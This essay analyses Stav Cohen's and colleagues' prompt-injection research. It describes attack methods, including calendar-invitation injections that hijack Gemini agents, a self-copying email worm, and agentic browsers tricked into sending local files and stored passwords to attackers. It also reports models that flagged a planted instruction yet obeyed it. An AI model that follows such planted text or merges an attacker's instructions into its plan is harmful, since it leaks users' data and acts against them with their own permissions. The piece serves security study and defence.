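# Stav Cohen on what prompt-injection research means for the security of AI agents

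## Who Stav Cohen is and what prompt injection is

Stav Cohen is a computer-security researcher who studies attacks on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to take actions such as sending email or opening web pages. He is a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. He also works at Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents, on the red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Most of his published work on AI concerns prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer.

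Cohen, alone or with co-authors, defends three claims about prompt injection. The first is that attacks on assistants the public already uses are practical and require neither rare skill nor special equipment. The second is that the risk grows as assistants gain tools and act with less supervision. The third is that vendors have to limit agents in ordinary program code, because a model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions. All three claims depend on how an assistant takes in text and what it can do afterwards.

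### How an assistant works

A language model by itself turns text into more text. It becomes an assistant when a developer gives it things to read, tools to call and permission to act for a user. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini assistants work. A central model talks to the user, breaks each request into tasks and passes them to smaller agents for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive or smart-home devices. The assistant's memory holds the current conversation, facts the user has saved, and material from the user's files, mail and meetings.

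In *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) traced how an email assistant they had built for testing handled a request to arrange a meeting. Given the incoming email, the model wrote a plan: find a free date, draft a reply, check that the reply is safe to send, and send it. The program then ran the steps in order, feeding the result of each into the next. The model composed the plan from a written description of the task and the available tools instead of following a sequence coded by a programmer, so the assistant can handle requests that nobody foresaw. This design also makes the assistant vulnerable, because anyone who can influence the model's output can influence what the program does next.

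The tools act with the user's own credentials. When an assistant sends an email, the mail server receives a valid request from a logged-in account, and nothing in the request shows whose idea the email was. Agentic browsers make the most extensive use of these credentials. They are web browsers with a built-in agent that reads pages and acts in the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the agent in ChatGPT Atlas views pages and clicks and types "just as you would". Cohen summed up what this means for security by calling an agent "an automated insider with your permissions" in *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas*, a Zenity Labs essay published in December 2025 under his name alone.

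### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Before the model writes anything, the program combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have fetched into a single sequence. This sequence goes into the context window, the stretch of text that the model processes at one time. Developers label who is speaking and put delimiters around documents, and they can train models to give those marks weight. But the marks only influence the model's output, so a sentence in a fetched email can still have the same effect as one the user typed.

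Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. A web shop that looks up a customer's name in a database can send the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command, whatever characters it contains. Language models have no such separation. As Cohen writes in the Zenity Labs essay, "Everything looks the same once it is inside the model." *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) draws the same contrast with conventional systems. It describes labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering but says they "do not create a hard security boundary". It lists better separation as an open research problem, in which the difficulty is making the labels effective.

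Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer and security writer, went further in his blog post on the Gemini study, Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025). He wrote that these systems have "no ability to separate trusted commands from untrusted data", and that there is no way to block the attacks as a class. Taken literally, the first claim is too strong, because models do ignore some planted instructions, and training makes them ignore more. Cohen recounts OpenAI's demonstration of an email that led Atlas to send a resignation message in the user's name; after an update, Atlas flagged the email instead. But nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore every planted instruction. Unlike the web shop's database, which never runs the customer's name as a command, a trained model still follows a planted instruction rarely, perhaps very rarely, and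 the attacker can keep trying.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and promptware

An attacker can type instructions into the assistant (direct prompt injection) or place them in content that the assistant reads for someone else, such as an email, an invitation or a web page (indirect prompt injection). Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves outside material, a stranger can reach the model without access to the user's account, by sending an email or putting text on a page that a search will find. They demonstrated this on Bing's chat assistant, code-completion tools and applications they had built themselves, and they compared processing untrusted text with running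 untrusted code.

In an invented example, Dana asks her assistant to summarise the week's email. One message, a cookery club's newsletter, contains a sentence asking AI assistants to end any summary with a recipe for lentil soup. If Dana's summary ends with the recipe, that is an indirect prompt injection. Dana did nothing careless, and the club never accessed her account. The injection would have been direct if Dana had typed the sentence herself to see whether she could get the assistant to depart from its developer's instructions.

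In direct injection the user is the attacker and the likely victim is the company that runs the application, whereas in indirect injection the user is the victim. Cohen and colleagues explained in 2024 that the industry had easily dismissed attacks on chatbots because a user gains nothing by tricking a chatbot into insulting him, and he can usually find any dangerous information it might give him through a web search. That reasoning fails once the model's output controls a program that has access to other people's money or mail.

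Cohen and his co-authors use the term "promptware" for inputs built to make an AI application behave like malware. The cookery newsletter would be close to promptware if its sentence also told the assistant to forward the newsletter to everyone in Dana's address book, whose assistants would then read it.

The definition of promptware has loosened over time. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues required two parts: a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model past its maker's safety rules, and a further command that does the damage. By 2025 Nassi and colleagues had dropped the jailbreak requirement and described prompts "engineered to behave like malware". Cohen's December essay counts any text, image or audio designed to trigger malicious activity, and treats prompt injection against agentic browsers as one type of promptware. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) applies the term to whole multistep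 attacks and lists outcomes including data theft, phishing from the victim's own account, physical effects and financial loss.

Dropping the jailbreak from the definition of promptware was sensible. Assistants routinely send emails and open windows for their users, so an attacker who wants either done has no safety rule to get past. But the term now covers far more, so counts of attacks from 2025 or 2026 cannot be compared with counts made under the 2024 definition.

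Greshake and colleagues had already written in 2023 that prompts could act as malware, and had foreseen worms that spread through email assistants. Cohen states on his website, "I introduced the concept of Promptware". The name and its first definition come from the joint paper of August 2024, on which he is the first of three authors, but the underlying idea is about eighteen months older.

### Cohen's work since 2024

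Cohen's doctoral research is about using generative AI safely in physical infrastructure, such as smart water networks, where people work alongside the software. From August to November 2023, he interned at Cornell Tech in New York, where he looked for ways to attack language models that handle images and sound as well as text.

The first well-known result came in March 2024. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) presented a prompt that makes a model copy the prompt into its output, so that it can spread from one email assistant to the next. They called the worm Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. According to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, nobody had seen it in the wild and the team had not tried it on a publicly available assistant. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025) published a revised version at ACM CCS, a leading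 academic security conference, with a new subtitle about preventing the worm's spread.

The same three authors followed it in August 2024 with the PromptWares paper, again testing only applications they had built. One attack sent the scheduling assistant into an endless loop of paid calls to its model. The other targeted a shop's chatbot and required no prior knowledge of how it was built. The input made the model survey its surroundings, list what was worth attacking, choose a target and act. This changed the shop's database in a way that could give a customer an unauthorised discount.

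In the 2025 Gemini study, Ben Nassi, Cohen and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Google's assistants in production. The attacks started from ordinary items such as calendar invitations. Google acknowledged the work and deployed new defences.

Since October 2025, Cohen has published mainly through Zenity Labs, his employer's research arm. Zenity Labs lists his posts up to March 2026, and its *Security Research* page includes a later one on Atlas. The Atlas post appeared in August 2026, when SecurityWeek covered it in *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*.

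| Date | Subject | Byline |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2025 | Security risks of AgentKit, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents | Cohen and Raul Klugman-Onitza |
| 10 October 2025 | Where AgentKit's guardrails fail | Cohen |
| 30 December 2025 | OpenAI's efforts to protect Atlas | Cohen |
| 4 February 2026 | Backdoors in OpenClaw, a personal agent | Cohen and João Donato |
| 18 February 2026 | Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | Cohen and João Donato |
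| 3 March 2026 | Two posts on Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser | Cohen |
| August 2026 | Hijacking Atlas through a comment on X | Cohen |

That August, Cohen also spoke at Black Hat USA, a large security conference, with Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer. According to Zenity (2026), they presented a class of weaknesses in agentic browsers that the company calls PleaseFix, and ended with the defences that had held up.

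### Whose views, and whose interest

The three papers each have three authors, and an outsider cannot tell who contributed which argument. The press mostly quotes Nassi, so a quotation about this research does not necessarily give Cohen's opinion. For instance, in IT Brew's report on Morris II, *AI worms demonstrate new kind of cyberattack* (2024), the line about a kind of attack "that hasn't been seen before" came from Nassi's comments to *Wired*. Nassi, now at Tel Aviv University, also gives his own talks on promptware, including *From prompt injection to Promptware* (2025) at Stanford.

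The posts Cohen wrote alone are better evidence of what he thinks, and the essay on Atlas is the most useful of them because it argues as well as reports. It directly supports the claim that risk is growing, arguing that an agent's failure produces a wrong action rather than just a wrong answer from a chatbot, and that the ways to influence an agent multiply faster than its abilities. For the claim that attacks are practical, Cohen points back to joint research, including the Gemini study. The plainest demand for limits in code also comes from joint work, Zenity Labs' *Analyzing The Security Risks of OpenAI's AgentKit*, in which Cohen and Klugman-Onitza call for "real enforceable boundaries" and say that classifying inputs as safe or unsafe is not enough. Writing alone nearly three months later, at the end of December, Cohen is milder. He calls OpenAI's cycle of attacking and retraining Atlas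 "the right direction" and most sharply criticizes advice that leaves users to write narrow requests and vet each risky action themselves. He seems less fatalistic than some of his headlines, such as "Local Files Are No Longer Safe", would suggest.

Zenity, which pays Cohen, sells protection against the attacks that its researchers publicise, and its research and sales are sometimes closely linked. In October 2025 Zenity Labs published its criticisms of AgentKit's guardrails. On 3 November Zenity (2025) announced a product to close those gaps and cited the research in the press release. Zenity's marketing text, *Closing the Guardrail Gap*, offers customers rule-based "hard boundaries", the kind of remedy that Cohen recommends. In the week of the Black Hat talk the company announced $125 million in new funding, and it put the research, the investment and an invitation to book a demonstration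 on a single page.

The warnings may still be true. Researchers can demonstrate an attack, and the product's vendor can confirm or dispute that it worked on a given day. The commercial interest is more likely to affect the wording, the severity rating and the proposed remedy. For example, on the scale that Nassi and colleagues used for Gemini, "zero-click" meant that the user did nothing, and an attack that waited for the user to ask about recent email scored a point lower. Zenity uses "zero-click" for the second kind of attack as well, which makes it sound worse although the danger to the user is the same. One such attack, on Anthropic's browser extension Claude in Chrome, begins when the user asks for a summary of the latest email.

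The diagnosis does not depend on Zenity. Greshake and colleagues published it in 2023, and Cohen's three papers list his university affiliations, not the company. OpenAI has a commercial reason to play the problem down, yet it wrote in the post that Cohen's essay answers that its browser agent "also becomes a higher-value target of adversarial attacks" as it becomes more helpful.

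## Are attacks on real assistants practical?

The main evidence for Cohen's claim that attacks are practical is the 2025 study of Google's Gemini assistants. Nassi and colleagues wrote it against a belief they found widespread in industry: that attacking an AI system takes a machine-learning specialist, expensive hardware and inside knowledge of the model. They hoped it would change minds about assistants as the remote hack of a Jeep Cherokee in 2015 had changed minds about connected cars. In the abstract of their conference talk, Nassi and colleagues promised to "shatter this misconception forever". Their argument has five premises:

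1. The target was a live product that the public was already using.
2. The attacker needs no GPUs (the processors that run AI models), no inside access and no expertise in machine learning.
3. The victim's email address and something to share, such as an invitation, an email or a document, are enough to deliver the attack.
4. The victim only makes an everyday request, such as asking about the week's meetings.
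5. The attack can do serious harm.

Premises 1 to 4 make the attacks practical, and premise 5 makes them dangerous.

### Fourteen scenarios

The team attacked Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They planted instructions in items that Gemini would read, mostly the titles of calendar invitations, then asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the result in a Tel Aviv apartment, where the lights went out, the shutters on four windows rolled up and the boiler came on.

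Nassi and colleagues sorted the scenarios into five classes by what the planted text takes control of, and gave each scenario a risk rating.

| Class | What the planted text affects | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The current conversation | Abusive speech (High), spam (Medium), phishing (Very High) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Facts the assistant saves for later conversations | Disinformation (Low) |
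| Tool misuse | The tools of the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (Medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | A different Gemini agent | Opening windows (Critical), turning on the boiler (High), switching lights (High) |
| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on the phone | Downloading a file (Medium), locating the user (High), streaming video of the user (Critical), leaking meetings (Very High), leaking emails (Critical), a worm (Critical) |

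The two kinds of automatic invocation are the most worrying. Google had designed Gemini so that only its central model could start another agent, but the team got around that limit. A calendar title could therefore affect the smart home. On Android phones, it could also open the web browser or Zoom, which are not part of Gemini. The spread of an attack from the first compromised component to others is called lateral movement.

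### How the risk scores work

The ratings come from a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a method that Nassi and colleagues adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. The assessor grades each threat for impact and likelihood, then looks up the rating for that combination in a matrix.

The assessor grades financial, operational, safety and privacy damage separately, each from negligible to critical, and takes the worst grade as the overall impact. For example, a loss of more than $10,000 or the theft of someone's emails is critical.

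Likelihood is the average of six scores between 0 and 3, with 3 the most favourable to the attacker. Most of the Gemini attacks get these scores:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop or smartphone is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | The attacker has the computing skills of a graduate |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | The attack can happen at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker must know the victim's email address |
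| Preparation time | 3 | Less than a day |
| User interaction | 2 | The victim makes a frequent kind of request |

The six scores add up to 15, an average of 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". Phishing scores 0 for user interaction, because the victim must also be persuaded to type in personal details. Its total is 13, an average of about 2.17, which counts as "likely". With a critical impact, that makes phishing a Very High risk instead of a Critical one.

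The study's best-known figure is that 73% of the threats pose a High to Critical risk. Its text lists four threats as Critical, two as Very High and four as High, which makes 10 of 14, or 71%. The summary table has two rows for video streaming, which the team triggered once through an invitation and once through an email. Counting rows gives 11 of 15, or 73%, and the talk abstract also mentions 15 exploitations. The table underrates one threat, downloading a file. It grades the safety impact as moderate but the overall impact as minor, although the overall impact should match the worst grade. With that corrected, the threat would also be High.

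None of this changes the results much, and neither would a dispute about the likelihood scores. A typical attack could lose four of its 15 points and still be "likely", and the matrix rates every likely threat of moderate impact or worse as at least High. The impact grades matter far more. The authors chose them and wrote the definitions around their own scenarios. A boiler coming on is an example of moderate safety damage, and an open window is an example of severe damage. So switching on somebody's lights is rated High, the same as finding out where that person is. If abusive speech, the boiler, the lights and the location attack were each graded as minor impact instead of moderate, the number of threats rated High to Critical would fall from 10 of 14 to 6.

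The word "likelihood" is also misleading, because the six factors measure how little an attack demands of the attacker and the victim, not how often it works or how many people want to try it. Nassi and colleagues also call the score "practicality", which is the better name.

### Do the premises hold?

The target was a live product, but it is less clear how well Google was defending it. Nassi and colleagues note that Google's protections either failed or were not yet in place at the time of their work. If the protections were running, the attacks got past them; otherwise, the study shows only that an undefended assistant is easy to attack.

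The claim about skill is true of anyone copying the attacks. Cohen told Wired that "it's plain English that we are using", and the researchers said almost anyone could develop such prompts. Their own scoring, however, assumes a graduate's knowledge of computing and less than a day of preparation. That time is plausible for someone who already has a working method, but it is a poor guide to how long finding one takes. The team built on a method that Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had first shown against Gemini in February 2024. Rehberger praised the new work but thought the attacks might take a hacker some effort. Most attackers in other areas of computer security also reuse what a few specialists discover, so the premise still holds in the weaker form that copying the attacks takes little skill.

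The most contested point is whether an attack can reach its target. Google Calendar lets users accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond to the email. Under the stricter settings, a stranger's invitation may never reach the calendar. Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management at Google Workspace, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default settings. They did not deny this in their reply, but said that some of the 14 attacks had also worked through an email subject or a document title. The reply is a good answer for the worst cases, because Nassi and colleagues describe email versions of two attacks that they rated Critical, the video stream and the leak of emails. They also note that the attacker may be a spouse, a boss or a former friend, whom the calendar already treats as known.

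The easiest premise to accept is that the victim makes an everyday request. People do ask assistants what is in their calendar, and it isn't careless to ask. Phishing is the exception, because the victim also has to hand over the details.

The harm demonstrated was sometimes less serious than the rating. The attack on meetings sent out six meeting titles. The attack on emails sent out the subject line of one message, but its rating is based on the possible theft of sensitive correspondence. Opening the windows is rated Critical because someone might photograph the resident through them, which the team did not test. The video attack demonstrated the harm directly, since Gemini opened Zoom and broadcast the user.

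Three of the 14 scenarios also have weaker support than the rest. For disinformation, the researchers rely on Rehberger's earlier demonstration and say they did not add their own. For phishing, they argue that their spam attack, which showed the user a link to a real Kickstarter project, could have shown a fraudulent link instead. For the worm, they describe how it could spread through Gemini but report no run in which it did. Without these three, eight of the remaining 11 scenarios are rated High or worse, which is again 73%.

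The most serious gap is that the study gives no success rates. A language model can respond differently to the same input each time, so a video proves only that an attack worked at least once. It might work half the time or one time in fifty. One success in fifty would be enough for a spammer who sends thousands of invitations, but not for someone trying to open a particular window on a particular night. Nassi and colleagues also write that they believe assistants were, as of early 2025, more susceptible to promptware than to traditional attacks on memory errors in software, but without success rates this can hardly be more than a belief.

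### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and the company asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. In June it asked the team to include a statement in the paper calling the techniques "theoretical" and describing "a focused, high-priority effort" to deal with them. Google extended the confirmations that users must give before sensitive actions, tightened its treatment of suspicious links and deployed classifiers to detect planted instructions. It then reran the researchers' prompts, with variations, to check that the defences worked.

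Those actions are better evidence of whether the attack is practical than the word "theoretical". A company would not rerun an attack against its new defences if the attack could not work in practice. "Theoretical" is fair only if it means that no criminal was known to have used the technique, which is what Wen told Wired. He called real-world prompt-injection attacks "exceedingly rare", but said that Google took the flaws "extremely seriously" and that the research had "accelerated" its defences. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* quotes him as hoping that everyday users would eventually not have to worry much about the problem.

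Google's tone has since become more sober. Gavish (2026), writing for the company's AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Other researchers had meanwhile found more flaws. *The Promptware Kill Chain* includes GeminiJack, a December 2025 flaw in the business version of Gemini that let attackers steal company data just by sharing a document or a calendar invitation. HKU's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites*, a university security alert, describes another flaw that let attackers access private meeting data and create deceptive calendar events. Google may well have stopped the attacks that Cohen's team reported, but calendar invitations remained a way to attack Gemini.

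### Feasible is not the same as common

Wen's remark and the Gemini study can both be right, because an attack can be easy to carry out and still be rare. The study is evidence that attacks are feasible, but finding out how often they happen requires searching for them. Several teams published results of such searches in 2026.

In April, Google reported on its security blog that it had searched for typical injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. It had Gemini sort the matches, then checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, business promotion, notes to guide AI summaries or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Google found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November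 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the growth may be from a very small base.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague (2026) measured how common injections are. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Website operators had placed about 80% of the injections themselves, and the most common template is simply an instruction to the model to return random numbers. Of the pages for which the team found a year-old copy, two-thirds already contained an injection in that copy.

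The same team tested whether models obey such text. They took 100 of the injections and had 13 models summarise the pages in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. Small open models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of trials, large open ones in 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed models in 0.6%. In six cases a model pointed out the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway. These rates show that the average injection on the web rarely works. They are weak evidence about the Gemini attacks, because the test involved no tools and the injections were mostly generic, whereas Cohen's team wrote theirs for one assistant.

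Security companies describe the same situation in more alarming terms. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, says that attackers are "actively" weaponising indirect injection. It presents 12 cases, including attempts to force a purchase, delete a database and obtain a company's contact data. It also describes a scam advertisement, first reported in December 2025, with hidden text meant to get it past an AI reviewer. The page contained 24 injection attempts, and Unit 42 calls it the first known case of its kind. However, Unit 42 grades severity by what the injected text asks for, and it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad checker. The most common aim in its data, at 28.6%, was to make the model produce irrelevant output.

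*The Promptware Kill Chain*, which Nassi and Schneier wrote with two colleagues, analyses 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. At least 21 of them passed through four or more of the seven stages of an attack, which include gaining entry, persisting and spreading. The Gemini study reached five. Most of the 36 are researchers' demonstrations, so the rising count shows that researchers have become better at these attacks, and perhaps that assistants have become more capable, but it does not show how often criminals attack. The first real financial loss on the list dates from November 2024, when someone got an AI agent called Freysa to release $47,000 in cryptocurrency by writing to it directly, rather than by attacking a user through a poisoned email or invitation.

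None of these web searches could detect attacks like those of Cohen's team, which arrived by calendar and email, because no public archive contains private mailboxes. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. Google is better placed than anyone to count malicious invitations, and Wen's "exceedingly rare" may rest on such data, but Wired reports no figure from him. The web searches therefore can neither confirm nor refute Wen's remark.

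A sceptic could argue that criminals would use these attacks more often if they were as cheap and easy as Cohen's team says. Google's partial explanation is that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that in the past even a compromised AI system often could not be relied on to carry out the malicious action. The missing success rates weaken the study most here, because an attack that costs nothing to send may still not be worthwhile if it usually fails. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication as assistants become more capable and attackers automate their work.

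Reports from later in 2026 fit that prediction. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text that tried to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks, which would spare users from having to find a method themselves. Both reports concern attempts rather than actual losses.

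The clearest case of deliberate prompt injection by a large organisation involves Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud company. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company said in December that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. It had been sending them as part of its measures against abuse. Like most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted, these came from the operator of a service the agents were visiting.

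## Does risk grow with tools and autonomy?

Cohen's second claim is that prompt injection becomes more dangerous as agents gain tools and work with less supervision. An attacker who plants an instruction can do only what the agent reading it can do. Making a model return random numbers wastes a little of somebody's time, but steering an agent with access to the user's email, files and passwords could do far more damage.

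He makes this argument in Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas* and in later posts about other agents. An agent's work includes reading content written by strangers. It cannot reliably distinguish that content from its user's request, and it acts with the user's permissions. So each new source it reads gives attackers another way in, and each new tool lets them do another kind of harm.

Each source can also be combined with each tool, so an agent with three sources and four tools has 12 possible routes from a planted text to a harmful action. Adding a fifth tool raises the count to 15. Connecting an email account instead, which adds both a source and a tool, raises it to 20. This is one way to understand Cohen's remark that as an agent becomes more capable, the number of ways to influence it "grows even faster". The count is only a rough guide to risk, because a weather lookup tool adds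 several routes but hardly any danger.

Cohen calls an agent "an automated insider with your permissions", comparing it to an employee whose valid login satisfies most security checks, whatever the employee then does. He repeated the comparison in August 2026, describing an AI browser as an employee who is "already logged in", according to Notebookcheck. The word "insider" suggests bad intentions, but a hijacked agent is more like an honest assistant who cannot recognise a forged memo.

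Zenity Labs calls the typical failure an intent collision, in which the agent merges the user's harmless request and the attacker's instructions into one plan. Suppose Dana asks her agent to accept an invitation to a cookery class, and the invitation contains an attacker's instructions to send her address book. After an intent collision, the agent plans to accept the invitation and send the address book. Dana gets what she asked for, so she has little reason to suspect anything. An intent collision is a form of indirect prompt injection rather than a new weakness.

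### A worm among email assistants

The assistant in the worm study had the fewest powers of any agent discussed here. It used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a store of documents and gives the relevant ones to the model along with the user's request. An email assistant of this kind stores incoming mail and consults it when drafting a message. The worm is an email whose text gets the model to break its rules, carry out a harmful task and copy the text into the new draft. Once the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it and the cycle can start again. In simplified notation, with G for the model and w for the worm's text:

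G(harmless text + w) → harmless text + w + p

Here p is the result of the harmful task, such as a list of phone numbers. Because w comes out unchanged, the next assistant can repeat the process.

In the earlier version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues tested the worm in a laboratory on an email program they had written. They picked 20 employees at random from the Enron archive, a collection of real company email, and gave each a store of 100 messages. They added the worm to every store and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write 3,000 emails: 1,000 from a subject line, 1,000 by expanding an existing text and 1,000 as replies. When the model received 20 stored emails as context, about one in five of the replies and expanded texts contained both the worm and private data. Fewer of the emails written from a subject line contained both. The worm's text was about Enron, which made the program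 more likely to retrieve it, so a generic worm would probably have spread more slowly.

In another test, the worm passed along chains of 20 employees, assuming each assistant had retrieved it from its store. Up to the 11th step, the worm copied itself and produced private data more than 90% of the time. After that, the rate fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the model received.

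Cohen and colleagues report a more alarming figure in the version published at ACM CCS in 2025, where each compromised client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. According to their code repository, the exact time depends on how many emails people send. If the earlier rate of one in five still applied, infecting 20 people would take about 100 emails, which is a lot for one person to send in one to three days unless many go to several recipients.

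Twenty new victims per client is a starting speed, and the spread would slow as the worm ran out of new people. One client would lead to 20, then 400, then 8,000 only if no two victims wrote to the same person. In a department of 21 people who write only to one another, the first victim infects the other 20, who then have nobody left to infect. Random contacts overlap too. In a company of 500, if 20 newly infected employees each sent 20 infected emails to random colleagues, the 400 emails would reach only about 264 people who did not already have the worm. Real contacts overlap more than random ones, because colleagues tend to know each other. The chain test could not measure this overlap, since each employee appeared only once in a chain.

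The worm also shows how much the harm depends on the tools. The model wrote the text of each email, but the program chose the recipient, so the worm could not send anything back to the attacker. It could only expose users' private information to the people they were writing to, and Cohen and colleagues say such an attack is meant to embarrass users. If the model had been able to choose recipients, the same worm could have sent that information to the attacker.

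*RAG-based GenAI Worm* (2024), a companion paper by the same team, notes that a user may spot the strange text before sending the draft. An assistant that sends replies by itself removes that safeguard, and this is the worm research's best support for Cohen's point about autonomy. The paper also supports his point about sources. Storing only emails that the user wrote would prevent the worm, but it would make the assistant less useful.

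Cohen and colleagues built a detector for assistants that do store incoming mail. It compares what goes into the model with what comes out, because a worm has to copy itself into the output to spread. The 2025 detector caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cases.

The team has since moved closer to real products. Their repository for the 2025 version of the paper lists a full demonstration on Gemini for Google Workspace. They had reported the worm to Google, OpenAI and LangChain, whose software they used to build their email program, but the earlier version mentions no reply.

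### Comet, with files and then passwords

Comet, an agentic browser made by the AI company Perplexity, could send data to an address of the attacker's choosing, which the email program could not do. For Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, published in March 2026, Cohen's team set up two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. The attacker sent a calendar invitation, and the victim asked Comet to accept it. Comet then found a file of dummy credentials on the victim's computer, read it and sent the contents to a website that the team controlled. Comet displayed a warning after sending the data in one run, but displayed none in another that ran in the background.

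An ordinary browser can open local files too, but only when the user tells it to. Comet's agent could open them based on its interpretation of what the user wanted. Perplexity classified the flaw as critical and added code to block the agent's access to local files. Zenity Labs confirmed in February 2026 that the attack no longer worked.

Zenity Labs' second *PerplexedBrowser* post describes attacks on Comet when it also had access to 1Password, a password manager. The victim had installed and unlocked 1Password's browser extension, which could stay unlocked for up to eight hours in the configuration Cohen tested. Comet opened the vault, revealed a stored password and sent it to the attacker. In another demonstration, it changed the 1Password account's own password and sent out the details needed to take over the account. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity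 at login, would have prevented the takeover but not the theft of passwords from the unlocked vault.

The companies left more of the protection against this attack to users. 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, but it published an advisory and added settings to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask before filling in passwords. Perplexity improved its detection of injections, tightened Comet's confirmation requirements and let users block the agent from chosen sites. When Zenity Labs published the post, users still had to turn on the 1Password settings and the site block themselves.

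The two attacks come close to a controlled comparison. The browser, the type of invitation and the victim's request were much the same, but access to 1Password increased the possible loss from the files on one computer to the passwords for most of a person's accounts. This is the clearest evidence that harm grows with access. It is weaker evidence of how often such attacks work. Zenity Labs argues that an attacker can refine an invitation on test accounts until it works reliably but, like the Gemini study, gives no success rate.

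### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as Slack. Depending on its settings, it can read and write files and run commands. In Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, Cohen and João Donato present a proof of concept in which an OpenClaw agent reads a document containing planted instructions and then adds a chat channel belonging to the attacker. The attacker uses that channel to copy and delete files on the victim's computer.

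Cohen and Donato also changed the file that sets the agent's standing behaviour and installed conventional remote-control software, so closing the chat channel would not have ended the intrusion. A single document led to lasting control of the machine, while in the Comet attacks the agent followed the attacker for only one task. The post doesn't mention a response from OpenClaw's developers.

Many OpenClaw agents also use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. By default, Moltbook's instructions have them check in every 30 minutes, so they read strangers' posts without a new request from their users. For Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, Cohen and Donato posted messages with a link to a harmless page and recorded who opened it. In less than a week they counted more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 "agent endpoints" in more than 70 countries.

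That count is uncertain. An endpoint here is an internet address, so an agent whose address changed could count twice, while several agents on one office network could count as one. A Zenity product page lists lower totals, of over 900 endpoints and 1,400 requests, perhaps from an earlier date. Some of the visitors may also not have been AI agents. According to Fortune (2026), the security company Wiz found only 17,000 people behind Moltbook's 1.5 million supposed agents, and found no check to tell real AI from scripts.

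More importantly, opening a link is ordinary behavior for an agent. The experiment shows that a few posters can reach many agents in many countries, but not that those agents would have obeyed a harmful instruction. In the researchers' trials, agents running on GPT-5.2 and Claude models largely ignored posts with simple injections. Zenity Labs reports no response from Moltbook.

### Which kinds of access are dangerous?

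An agent with more access can do more harm, since one that cannot reach your files cannot delete them. The cases also show that an attacker can turn that access against its owner using only text. They do not show that every tool adds the same amount of danger, and other researchers have tried to identify which combinations of tools matter.

In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison praised Atlas's "logged out mode", in which the agent browses without the user's credentials. He thought the logged-in mode was "where things get scary", and he remained sceptical of browser agents in general. His best-known idea about agents, the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, explains this preference. An agent with all three can leak its user's secrets to an attacker, and removing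 any one of them prevents the leak.

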